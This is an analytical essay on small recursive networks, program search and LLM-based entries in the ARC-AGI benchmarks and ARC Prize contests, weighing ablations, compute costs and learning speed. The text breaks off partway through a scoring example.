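ARC Prize's most telling experiment reduced HRM's training set. Sapient had trained HRM on 960 puzzles, including the example pairs from the 400 puzzles in the test. This was legitimate because the answers to the test grids stayed hidden. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles and trained HRM only on the examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%, against 41% before, so about three quarters of its score came from training on those examples.

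### A label for every puzzle

HRM and TRM receive one grid at a time, plus a label identifying the puzzle, whereas a person or an LLM gets the examples and the test grid together. Suppose the falling-block puzzle is number 17. During training, the network gets the first example's input with label 17 and has to produce that example's output, then does the same for the second example, and so on through all the variants. At test time it gets only the test grid and label 17, so anything it has learned about the rule must be stored in its parameters and in the numbers that make up the label.

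When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced each puzzle's label with a blank or random one, TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero. This follows from TRM's design and doesn't show that it had memorised any answers. A grid with three coloured cells can fit many rules, and the network could identify the right one only from the label.

TRM cannot attempt a puzzle it has not trained on, because each new puzzle needs a new label, and the label is useless until it has been trained. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each label may work like a stored program, with the small network as the machine that runs it. If so, a trained network should be able to handle a new puzzle by learning only a new label. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) tested this and reported a score near zero. Only retraining the whole network worked well, so what TRM had learned from earlier puzzles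 was not enough for it to apply a new rule.

The labels also add to TRM's size. Every variant of every puzzle has its own label, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts. For 1,000 puzzles with 1,000 variants each, that makes 512 million numbers, so McGovern concludes that TRM is closer to a 500-million-parameter model than a 7-million-parameter one. Only one label is active at a time, so the smaller figure is a fair guide to the work done per step, but it understates how much the system can store.

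In TRM's favor, it changes its own parameters when it meets a new problem, so it arguably learns more like people do than an LLM with fixed parameters. Training on earlier puzzles also helps it with new ones. After training on 1,280 public puzzles, McGovern's TRM needed only 12,500 further training steps to reach 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas training from scratch takes about 700,000. The label isn't essential to the idea either. Sapient told ARC Prize that an earlier version of HRM, which saw the examples directly, worked well when it had more puzzles to train on, but ARC offers so few that labels worked better.

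Still, a general learner should be able to attempt a new puzzle without retraining. HRM took more than nine hours to train on and answer 100 hidden puzzles, and it would have needed another training run to attempt one more.

### Similar scores from plainer systems

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Mithil Vakde, describes an ordinary eight-layer transformer that matches TRM on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles and scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The transformer has no loop and no hidden draft, so its results are evidence against recursion being the breakthrough. Training and testing took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, while TRM's run took about three days on four H100s, which would cost roughly $580 at $2 per chip-hour.

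Vakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an earlier version that scored 27.5% for $2. The improvement came mostly from standard upgrades: more modern transformer parts, more varied data and twice as many layers. Like TRM, Vakde's network trains on the test puzzles' examples, uses altered copies and has a learned label for each puzzle. Training it without the labels lowered the score to 24%, and so did replacing its three-dimensional encoding of cell positions with a one-dimensional one. The 24% isn't comparable with TRM's zero, because Vakde trained a network without labels from the start, while Roye-Azar and colleagues removed them from a network already trained with them.

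When Vakde trained the transformer on one puzzle at a time, it scored 20%, the same as CompressARC. For each puzzle, CompressARC trains a new network from random parameters on that puzzle alone, reads off the answer and discards the network (Liao and Gu, 2025, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*). Each network has 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

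CompressARC relies on the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. One way to describe the falling-block examples is to list every cell of every grid, but it is shorter to list only the inputs and add the rule that coloured cells fall, which determines the outputs. Training rewards the network for reproducing the puzzle's grids and penalises it for the amount of information it needs to do so. A network that has found a compact description can also fill in the missing output. CompressARC's design is heavily engineered for grids, so it starts with more built-in knowledge than its lack of training data suggests.

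ARC Prize guessed that HRM would also score about 20% if it trained on each puzzle separately, but did not test this. If that is right, a two-speed recurrent network, an ordinary transformer and a compressor all score about the same when trained only on a single puzzle's examples, and most of the remaining difference comes from whether they can also train on other puzzles.

Case and Danger's solver, AlexNot, has no neural network. It starts with simple programs, alters them at random, and keeps those that reproduce the examples with few errors and little code. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as objects and counting, steer the search towards likely changes. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Anyone can read the program it finds and see what rule it applies. Case and Danger present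 AlexNot as showing what neural networks lack.

The table compares these systems and two later recursive networks, the Universal Reasoning Model and the Simplified Tiny Recursive Model (STRM), on the public test puzzles.

| System | Design | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Two recursive networks | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | One recursive network | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Ordinary transformer | 44% | 7% |
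| CompressARC | New network for each puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | Program search, no network | not given | 13% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | Recursive transformer | 54% | 16% |
| STRM | TRM with a single state | 50% | 8% |

The small differences in the last column mean little. The public ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 puzzles, so HRM and TRM differ by only about three puzzles. McGovern's close copy of TRM scored 10% because training runs vary. AlexNot solved 16 puzzles, which is a clearer lead over TRM, although anyone writing pattern detectors by hand can look at the public puzzles as they work.

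*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for recursion. It compares looped and ordinary transformers on ARC-AGI-1 using equal compute. A four-layer transformer that ran through its layers eight times scored 40.0%. The best ordinary transformer, with 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters, scored 23.75%. The looped network reached 53.8% when Gao and colleagues added a small convolution, which mixes information between neighbouring positions, and ignored errors from the earliest loops. This is well above TRM, even though TRM's published score allows two attempts per puzzle and theirs counts only one.

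I give this comparison less weight because its ordinary transformers were weak. The eight-layer ones scored between 7% and 11%, while Vakde's eight-layer transformer scored 44%. One large 16-layer network got nothing right on its first attempt, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the design. Gao and colleagues kept the training recipe close to the one used for HRM and TRM, and a recipe tuned for loops may not suit networks without them. Their own ablations also show that ordinary parts matter a lot, since replacing the gated activation function with a simpler one lowered the score by more than 15 points. Vakde lists the same part among the upgrades that helped most.

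Recursion seems to help when everything else stays fixed, and it certainly saves parameters, but it isn't necessary for a score like TRM's. The only benefit Vakde accepts as confirmed is that a loop lets a chip do more computation without fetching more parameters from memory. A fairer test would add a loop to Vakde's transformer and tune the versions with and without the loop equally hard.

The details of recursive networks also keep proving replaceable. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged TRM's y and z into one state and its nested loops into one loop. A naive version overfits badly, solving more than 99% of its training Sudokus but under 60% of new ones. Their version, STRM, changes some of the numbers in the state quickly and others slowly, and reads the answer only from the slow ones. It beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1.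 Glass and colleagues think the slow path prevents memorising because a result has to persist over many steps before it can affect the answer. The two speeds in Sapient's design may therefore have been useful, though for a reason that had little to do with planning.

An ordinary transformer can match TRM's 45% on ARC-AGI-1 for 67 cents, so that score is almost no evidence that another kind of AI is overtaking large language models.

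### Moving recursion into language

A recursive network would be a more serious rival to LLMs if its advantage carried over to the tasks people use LLMs for, but most of TRM's successors in 2026 were still puzzle solvers. Glass and colleagues list more than a dozen, including one that solves 99.90% of Sudoku-Extreme. That is impressive for a network, although conventional programs have solved such puzzles for decades.

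TRM is hard to apply to text because it revises a whole grid at once, while a language model writes from left to right. In *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) built a version that could see only earlier characters and started with a fresh y and z for each new character. They gave it the same number of passes through a transformer block as an ordinary transformer and tested both on short strings. The ordinary transformer copied and reversed the strings perfectly and got 80% of the characters right in addition problems. The TRM version scored between 10% and 12% on all three tasks.

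These numbers are so low that they are probably weak evidence about recursion in general. A network that can't copy ten characters has failed to train. TRM normally builds on its earlier drafts, so resetting y and z may have removed what makes it work. A simpler variant, which kept two states but dropped the inner loop, was among the best designs in the study. This fits the evidence from ARC, where the nested structure also added little.

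*CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) explores whether an HRM-style loop lets a compact language model adapt how much it computes. Sapient itself made a more ambitious attempt in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training a language model with 1 billion parameters in 46 hours for about $1,470. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These scores are roughly level with those of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which took 96 to 432 times as much compute to train.

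Most of that saving doesn't come from the architecture. Wang and colleagues made two other changes, both of which an ordinary transformer can use. The model trains only on questions with answers, and it learns to predict the answers and not the questions. It can also take in a whole question at once, where a standard LLM lets each word draw only on the words before it. They added these changes one at a time, with equal compute throughout:

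| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | School maths (GSM8K) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer predicting all the text | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Predicting only the answers | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| Also taking in the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| Also using HRM's architecture | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

HRM's architecture accounts for 7.6 of the 20 points gained on MMLU and 9.5 of the 36 gained on school maths, a larger improvement than it made on ARC. But the looped model does about four times as much computation per word as a plain model of its size, so Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 3 billion parameters on the same compute budget. The best of these reached 56.7% on MMLU, which narrows HRM's lead to four points.

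The training data also tilt the comparison with other open models in HRM-Text's favor. Other models wrote some of the answers it learned from, and the compute estimate leaves out the compute used to train those models. The data also include FLAN, a large collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions, so HRM-Text had a lot of practice at questions in the style of the tests.

Jolicoeur-Martineau improved accuracy on Sudoku by replacing HRM's two networks with one, but two networks worked better on text. Wang and colleagues also trained a TRM-style model, in which the fast and slow parts share their parameters. At 1 billion parameters, its training was unstable and it scored 67.6% on school maths, compared with 84.5% for HRM. At 0.6 billion, it roughly matched HRM but needed twice the compute. The Sudoku models had only a thousand puzzles to learn from and risked memorising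 them, while the text models had 40 billion tokens.

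## Low-cost systems in the ARC Prize contests

TRM, HRM and most of the other small networks got their scores on public puzzles, using whatever hardware their developers chose. The yearly ARC Prize contests use hidden puzzles and fixed hardware, so a low-cost system's success there is harder to dismiss. According to Faisal, the organisers announced on December 4, 2026, that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

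The score alone is consistent with two explanations. Fields Model may have learned to do this mainly from puzzles, which would make it one of the clearest signs so far of a rival to LLMs. Or Chen may have started from an open LLM (one whose parameters anyone can download), in which case the result mostly shows that open LLMs have improved.

### What the contests control

ARC-AGI-2 has 240 hidden puzzles. Contestants upload a program, which runs on all of them and gets two attempts at each test grid. Half of the puzzles are semi-private, and contestants see their scores on these during the contest. Scores on the other half, which is private, determine the prizes.

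The program has no internet access, so it can't send the puzzles to GPT or Claude. ARC Prize's rules also require contestants to publish their code before they receive an official private score, which lets other people find out why an entry worked.

The compute limit is tight. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), contestants may use four Nvidia L4 chips for at most 12 hours, which works out to 12 minutes per puzzle on one modest chip. ARC Prize (2025) put the cost of that year's winning entry at $0.20 per puzzle, or about $48 for the whole hidden set. In the time allowed, an open LLM with 27 billion parameters can write about 21 million tokens, or 62,000 per test grid, which is enough for one long attempt at each grid but not two.

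The ARC-AGI-3 contest gives each entry one larger chip, an RTX PRO 6000, for nine hours. There are 110 hidden games, so each entry has less than five minutes per game.

These limits don't cover work done before the upload. A contestant may use any openly licensed model, and the cost of pretraining it isn't counted, even if its developer spent a million dollars.

### How NVARC solved its puzzles

NVARC won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%. Its members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, work at Nvidia. Their system depends heavily on an LLM. They started from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open LLMs from the Chinese company Alibaba.

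The team first taught the model to read and write grids. There are too few real ARC puzzles for this, so they used progressively stronger open models to generate synthetic ones, according to NVIDIA. They also added several existing collections and made altered copies, for a total of 3.26 million training samples.

During the contest, the system trains again on each hidden puzzle before answering it, which researchers call test-time training. In the falling-block puzzle, for instance, it could hide the output of Example 2, show the model Example 1 and train the model to fill in the missing grid. Then it could swap the examples. As with HRM and TRM, rotated and recoloured copies provide many more exercises. To save time and memory, the system leaves the LLM's own parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers, which it can discard after each puzzle.

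NVARC took this part of the design, and the search that follows, from the ARChitects, the team that came second in 2025 with 16.53%. The search builds the answer grid token by token and follows every branch to which the LLM gives an overall probability above a cut-off. For the falling-block puzzle it might end up with two candidates:

```
Test input    Candidate A    Candidate B
G . .         . . .          . . .
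B . R         G . .          . . .
. . .         B . R          B . R
```

In A, green lands on top of blue. In B, green has fallen into the cell that blue occupies and vanished. The system then asks how probable each candidate looks when it rotates, mirrors or recolours the whole puzzle, and multiplies the results. With invented numbers:

| | Original | Rotated | Mirrored | Recoloured | Product |
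|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.0079 |
| Candidate B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The rule is the same in every orientation of the grid, so a correct answer should look reasonable in all of them. A wins easily on that test, although B would have won on the original puzzle alone. The system can submit both because it has two attempts.

NVARC's winning 2025 entry also included components based on TRM, a recursive network, but they probably contributed little to the win. Nguyen and Trinh report that the full entry scored 27.64% on hidden puzzles in 2025, and that a later version of the LLM part alone reached 29.72%.

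### What the other leading entries contain

The ARChitects' 2024 entry used an open 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia (the ARChitects, 2025). Their 2025 entry used a different kind of LLM, a masked-diffusion model, which starts with a blanked-out answer and fills in the whole grid over several passes. This differs substantially from writing left to right, but the system still began with a pretrained model.

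Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December 2026 with 72.56%. Its entry for the contest's earlier June milestone was called The Duck. According to ARC Prize's account of that round, The Duck is an open LLM, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, that treats each game as a programming problem. A small program turns the state of the game into Python variables. The LLM looks at the board as a picture or a grid of characters, reasons about it, writes and runs code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats the process. When its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) fills up, the program deletes the oldest messages and continues.

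Tufa credited its gains to better base models and to giving the LLM images as input. The team's hand-built tools made the results worse. The second- and third-place entries both ran Gemma 4, an open Google LLM with 31 billion parameters, and prompted it for the next moves. The third-place entry had extra components for comparing possible actions, but all of them were switched off in its best run. The performance of all three systems therefore came mostly from the LLM.

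Tufa had won a 2025 trial of the games with StochasticGoose, a very different program that did not use an LLM. It scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, and worked mostly by brute force, trying actions that changed the picture. It did badly once the organisers began to count wasted moves. ARC Prize calls The Duck the spiritual successor to StochasticGoose, although The Duck relies on an LLM.

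It is less clear how Tufa's final entry reached 72.56%. It may use a newer open LLM, and Tufa may also have trained it on many practice games. The rules allow such training, and it would not count toward the contest's compute limit.

The news reports don't answer the more important question of how Fields Model works. Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds only that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Three other teams passed 85%, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set.

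Fields Model probably contains a pretrained LLM. The two best entries of 2025 did, and so did the three best ARC-AGI-3 entries in June. Nguyen and Trinh got 56.67% on the semi-private puzzles from an open LLM in November, within the same limits. Four teams are unlikely to have passed 85% that same month without using the strongest free component available. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open, so other researchers can check this by removing the LLM or replacing it with an older one.

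One entry in the 2026 results, a model with 76 million parameters that its developer trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

| Entry | Test | Score | Starts from a pretrained LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | Yes, 4 billion parameters |
| The ARChitects, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 16.53% | Yes |
| Fields Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | Not reported, but probably |
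| Nguyen and Trinh, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 56.67% | Yes, 125 billion parameters |
| 76-million-parameter model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, public leaderboard | 35.69% | No |
| The Duck, June 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | not given | Yes, 27 billion parameters |
| Tufa Labs, December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Not reported, but its June entry did |

### An account of NVARC's compute

The $0.20 per puzzle covers only the compute that NVARC used while answering. To judge whether NVARC has a better way of learning, an observer also has to count the compute its developers used for training and the compute other people had already used to make the models and data it was built on.

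An L4 chip performs at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision common in training, so four of them can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ in 12 hours. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If NVARC's samples averaged 3,000 tokens, training the 4-billion-parameter model once on all 3.26 million samples took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and several passes would bring the total close to 10²¹. Alibaba reports pretraining the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. By the same rule, pretraining a model of this size on that many tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ operations.

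| Where the compute went | Operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answering, including test-time training | at most 2 × 10¹⁹ | Contest limit and chip speed |
| NVARC's own training | 2 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | Estimate, with sample length assumed |
| Writing the synthetic puzzles | 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ | Guess |
| Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 9 × 10²³ | Estimate from the number of tokens |

The contest limit therefore covers about 0.002% of the total. At $2 per chip-hour, pretraining on H100s would have cost roughly $1.2 million, compared with $48 for answering the puzzles. Any of these estimates could be several times too high or too low, and the limit would still cover only a tiny fraction of the total.

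The total is also too low because it leaves out the training of the larger models that wrote the synthetic puzzles. Alibaba refined its small Qwen3 models on the outputs of much bigger ones, and the table omits their training too. It would be unfair to count all of this training in NVARC's total, since millions of other people use the same models, but NVARC did benefit from what those models had learned.

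Vakde's small transformer used at most about 10¹⁸ operations in its 90-minute run and scored 7% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. NVARC used roughly 800,000 times as much compute and scored three to four times as high on the private puzzles.

### Why inherited compute matters

The compute used to pretrain the model does not matter to someone who only wants puzzles solved cheaply, because that training is already done, the model is free, and each additional puzzle costs 20 cents.

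Open LLMs keep improving whether or not a rival to LLMs exists, so each year contestants can download a better one, adapt it to the contest's grid puzzles and beat the previous winner. A low-cost winner built this way is about as likely to appear if another kind of AI is overtaking LLMs as if none is, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Nguyen and Trinh tried three open models on the same hardware. NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33.06% after they improved it. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer reasoning model, scored 44.03%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, scored 56.67%. They had to remove some of its less useful parts to leave enough memory for long answers.

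Their work on the 27-billion-parameter model is only weak evidence for clever design, because their changes mostly let the LLM do within 12 hours what it could already do with more time. It began at 26.81%, and most of the gain to 44.03% came from changes in how they ran it. ARC Prize had already measured the original model at 42.4% with no time limit, at $0.45 per puzzle. The team limited how long the model could think and gave every grid one long attempt before any grid got another. After each answer, the model also wrote a Python program for the same rule, which the system checked against the examples. If the program reproduced them all, its output could serve as the second attempt.

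A system with little inherited compute can't owe its score to better LLMs. If it does well, the reason must be its learning method, its practice puzzles or the knowledge its developers built in. Researchers still have to rule out the last two before crediting the learning method, as the previous section showed for HRM and TRM.

If a contestant combined an open LLM with a new learning component, the total compute would look the same as NVARC's even if the new component produced most of the result. As with any other mixed system, someone would have to swap in a weaker LLM to find out how much the new component contributed.

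It seems fair to count pretraining against a machine without counting evolution against a person, because a genome can hold far less knowledge than a model can take from 36 trillion tokens of text. People also do well at ARC puzzles without having practised on millions of similar ones. Evolution presumably gave them something closer to a learning method than to a store of knowledge, and that is roughly what Byrnes expects the rival to have.

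### Entries that inherit little

AlexNot, Case and Danger's program search, uses no pretraining. It processes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware. Case and Danger used the rest of the 12 hours to run NVARC, and the combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard.

The gain over NVARC alone may be partly luck. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released model repeatedly and got an average of 28.96%, and scores for identical set-ups had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combination scored 2.6 points above that average, so a good run of NVARC could produce much of the difference. A count of AlexNot's operations also omits what Case and Danger contributed by writing its pattern detectors by hand.

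An ARC-AGI-3 entry that started with little prior knowledge scored only 0.20% on the public leaderboard. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes the agent, whose world model trained only on the 25 public games. It predicts what the screen will show after each possible action, uses the predictions to choose, and updates itself after every move. This is much closer to what LeCun and Silver have in mind than anything Tufa entered in June. One weak entry doesn't refute the approach, particularly when the agent had only 25 games to learn from and under five minutes to play each hidden one. It also lacked the lifetime of experience that a person brings to a new game and the large amount of text about games that an LLM has learned from.

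The 76-million-parameter model is more encouraging for a rival to LLMs. It is about a fiftieth of the size of NVARC's LLM and has no pretraining, yet it scored 35.69%, compared with 34.86% for Nguyen and Trinh's best run of their improved NVARC model. Given how much scores vary, it is safer to treat the two as equal. Even if its developer had used a hundred times the compute needed to train a model that size on NVARC's samples once, its total compute would be less than a thousandth of NVARC's.

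The main uncertainty is where the system's practice puzzles came from. NVARC published its solution, so a contestant could train a small network from scratch on puzzles generated by large LLMs. The network would then have absorbed some of the LLMs' information about which rules people find natural, without reusing any of their parameters.

A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, using a program with no language model at any stage. Someone could train the small network on these and the real puzzles, then compare its score with the original 35.69%. If it kept most of that score, LLM-written puzzles would no longer explain it. The next step would be to train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same data, since Vakde's transformer matched TRM.

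Until someone does this, the 76-million-parameter model is moderate evidence that a small network can learn much more from puzzles than TRM did. For an observer looking for a rival to LLMs, it is probably more worth following up than the 91.25% result.

### Comparisons with last year's frontier

In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. The best system of any kind, a program by the company Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro refine its own answers, scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. Eleven months later, Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67% at about $0.20 per puzzle.

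Two contestants in Hanoi beat the previous year's frontier at about 1/150 of the cost, but they did it with an LLM, not a new kind of AI. Frontier LLMs had also improved by then. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026. Fields Model scored slightly lower, although the two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

LLMs get cheaper quickly without any change of approach. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold per year. At that rate, Opus 4.5's 37.6% would cost about $0.17 per puzzle by December 2026, so an ordinary LLM should be able to match that score within the contest's budget. Comparing a cheap new system with Opus 4.5 would therefore mistake a year of LLM progress for an advantage of the new system's approach.

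The average rate doesn't fully explain Nguyen and Trinh's result, since it would only reduce Poetiq's $30 to about $2.30. But costs on some tests fall much faster. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop, or at least 80-fold per year. At that rate, Poetiq's score would cost about $0.38 after a year, not far from the contest's $0.20.

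Falling costs explain less of Fields Model's result. Nobody had verified a score near 91% at any price a year earlier, so there is no earlier price to project from. A better baseline is what open LLMs could do in the same month on the same hardware. One measure of that is Nguyen and Trinh's 56.67%. The remaining 35 points could come from a new way of learning, but they could also come from a better open model or a lot of extra training on ARC-style puzzles.

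### Tuning to one kind of puzzle

Hidden puzzles prevent a system from memorising answers, but it can still specialise in the format. The puzzles' rules draw on a limited set of ideas, so with enough practice on similar puzzles, a system can learn which rules are likely before it sees a new puzzle.

ARC Prize thinks this had already happened to frontier models by 2025. Its staff tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles sent as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether Google had intended that, or how much it had helped.

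Nguyen and Trinh found something similar when they trained NVARC's model further. Training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, but adding their 95,993 synthetic puzzles brought no further improvement. The synthetic puzzles had varied rules but looked different from ARC's. For instance, they always used six colours, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the example pairs, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public test set. A system that was getting better at learning rules in general should still have gained something from them. The effect of the real tasks was small and the scores are noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the gain came from familiarity with ARC.

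A stronger check is to try a system on a different kind of test. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. The games are harder in several ways, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that these models specialised in grid puzzles. But the results show that a score around 80% on the puzzles is very little help in predicting how a system will handle an unfamiliar game.

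Chen also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which is some evidence against narrow tuning. The evidence would be stronger if Chen used the same system in both contests, but contestants can enter a separate program in each.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The most informative scores will be the ones existing systems get in the first days, before anyone has generated millions of practice tasks in the new format. If the 76-million-parameter model's method did well then, after training only on the supplied examples, its success would be much harder to attribute to familiarity with coloured grids.

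## Agents that learn from as little experience as people

Developers can prepare for any puzzle format once they have seen it, so a sign that depends less on the format would be useful, and learning speed is an obvious candidate. A person usually works out the rules of an unfamiliar game within minutes, whereas for years the best game-playing programs needed weeks of play. Many researchers expected that closing this gap would require something other than an LLM.

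The term "sample efficiency" mixes up three quantities. Suppose a woman tries the game version of the falling-block puzzle and finishes the opening level in 10 actions. Those 10 actions are her experience on the new task. Her earlier experience includes a lifetime of handling solid objects and perhaps some Tetris. She may also stare at the screen for a minute before pressing a key, which is computation per unit of experience. A system can reduce one of these quantities by using more of the others. With enough practice on similar games, it has little left to learn in a new one, and by thinking for longer it can learn more from each action.

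LLMs seemed inherently weak at learning from little experience because they train on far more text than anyone could read, and their parameters stay fixed afterwards. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in spring 2026 that even reasoning models do well only in subjects where they have broad knowledge and where a program could check their answers during training. People can reason about things they know almost nothing about. If the paper was right, scaling would extend LLMs to more subjects without making them learn faster, and a machine that learned as quickly as a person would probably use a different algorithm.

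### Two hours of Atari

Atari games were the standard test of learning speed for most of the past decade. DeepMind's DQN learned to play 49 of them using only the screen and the score, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). It practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while the professional tester it was compared with had practised for about two hours.

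In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) gave agents about the same two hours of play. Their benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames at 60 frames per second, so an agent gets 111 minutes per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. Their own agent's median score was about 14%.

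EfficientZero passed the tester two years later. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) started from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead. With only two hours of play, MuZero's model is poor, because it learns mainly from rewards and many games give few of them. EfficientZero also has to predict an internal description of the next screen, so it learns from every action, whether or not the action scores. Its mean score was 194% and its median 109%. The mean is much higher because scores in a few games have no natural ceiling.

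BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") got a similar result without searching ahead. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) used a much larger network than was usual for this test and adjusted it eight times after every action, each time on 32 remembered moments, so BBF trained on each moment about 250 times on average. That much repetition normally makes a network overfit to its early experience, so the procedure periodically resets part of the network and lets it relearn from memory. BBF matched the tester on the average of the middle half of its results.

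Scores have kept rising, but more slowly. EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of about 243% in 2024. TWISTER, a 2025 agent by Burchi and Timofte that plans without search, reached 162%.

By this measure, machines outside the LLM tradition have learned Atari games as efficiently as people since 2021, and no wider shift followed. The agents learned each game from random parameters, with no earlier experience. This impressed people less than it might have for two reasons. First, a machine that reacts within a few frames has an advantage in games of reflexes, which can make up for a poor grasp of the rules. Second, the benchmark records only the score after two hours, while people do most of their learning much earlier. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded people's learning curves and found that they could play several of the games well after only minutes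 of play.

### Agents that write down the rules

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) then built an agent to match those curves. EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent, represents a game as a short program that lists the kinds of object, how each kind moves and what happens when two kinds touch. In the falling-block game, it might start with several possible rules for what happens when a blue block touches a red one: one stops, one disappears, or they swap places. It would then steer a blue block into a red one to find out, discard the rules that predicted the wrong outcome, and plan with the rest.

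EMPA learned 90 simple video games about as quickly as 300 human players did, while standard deep learning agents needed far more experience or never finished. But EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. Its programming language also contains the games' basic ideas, such as walls, pushing, chasing and collecting. Nobody has shown that the method works where the designer can't supply this information in advance.

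AXIOM removes some of this help. The company VERSES published it in 2025, in *AXIOM: Learning to Play Games in Minutes with Expanding Object-Centric Models*, by Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues. AXIOM works from the pixels, without a neural network or gradient descent. It represents the picture as a set of objects, sorts them into types, and describes their motion with simple linear rules. When no existing rule explains an event, it adds one, and it regularly merges redundant rules.

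VERSES gave AXIOM 10,000 actions in each of ten games, a tenth of the Atari allowance. AXIOM matched or beat both BBF and DreamerV3, a well-known agent with a learned world model, in all ten, with at most a quarter of BBF's parameters. This is a gain in learning speed from a different algorithm, but VERSES designed the games, and AXIOM's built-in assumptions fit them closely. The games consist of a few plainly coloured objects on a clean background. BBF's developers had also tuned it for ten times as much play. The result would be much stronger evidence if an outside group repeated it on games that VERSES had not designed.

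### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 tests the same ability without rewarding reflexes. Nothing moves until the player acts, so the number of actions measures how much a player had to try before understanding the game. For each level a player finishes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula:

```
level score = (human actions / AI actions)², at most 1.15

game score  = average of the level scores, with level 1 weighted 1,
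              level 2 weighted 2, and so on
```

Unfinished levels score zero, and the share of the weights belonging to finished levels sets a ceiling on the game score. Suppose an AI plays a five-level version of the falling-block game, with invented numbers:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
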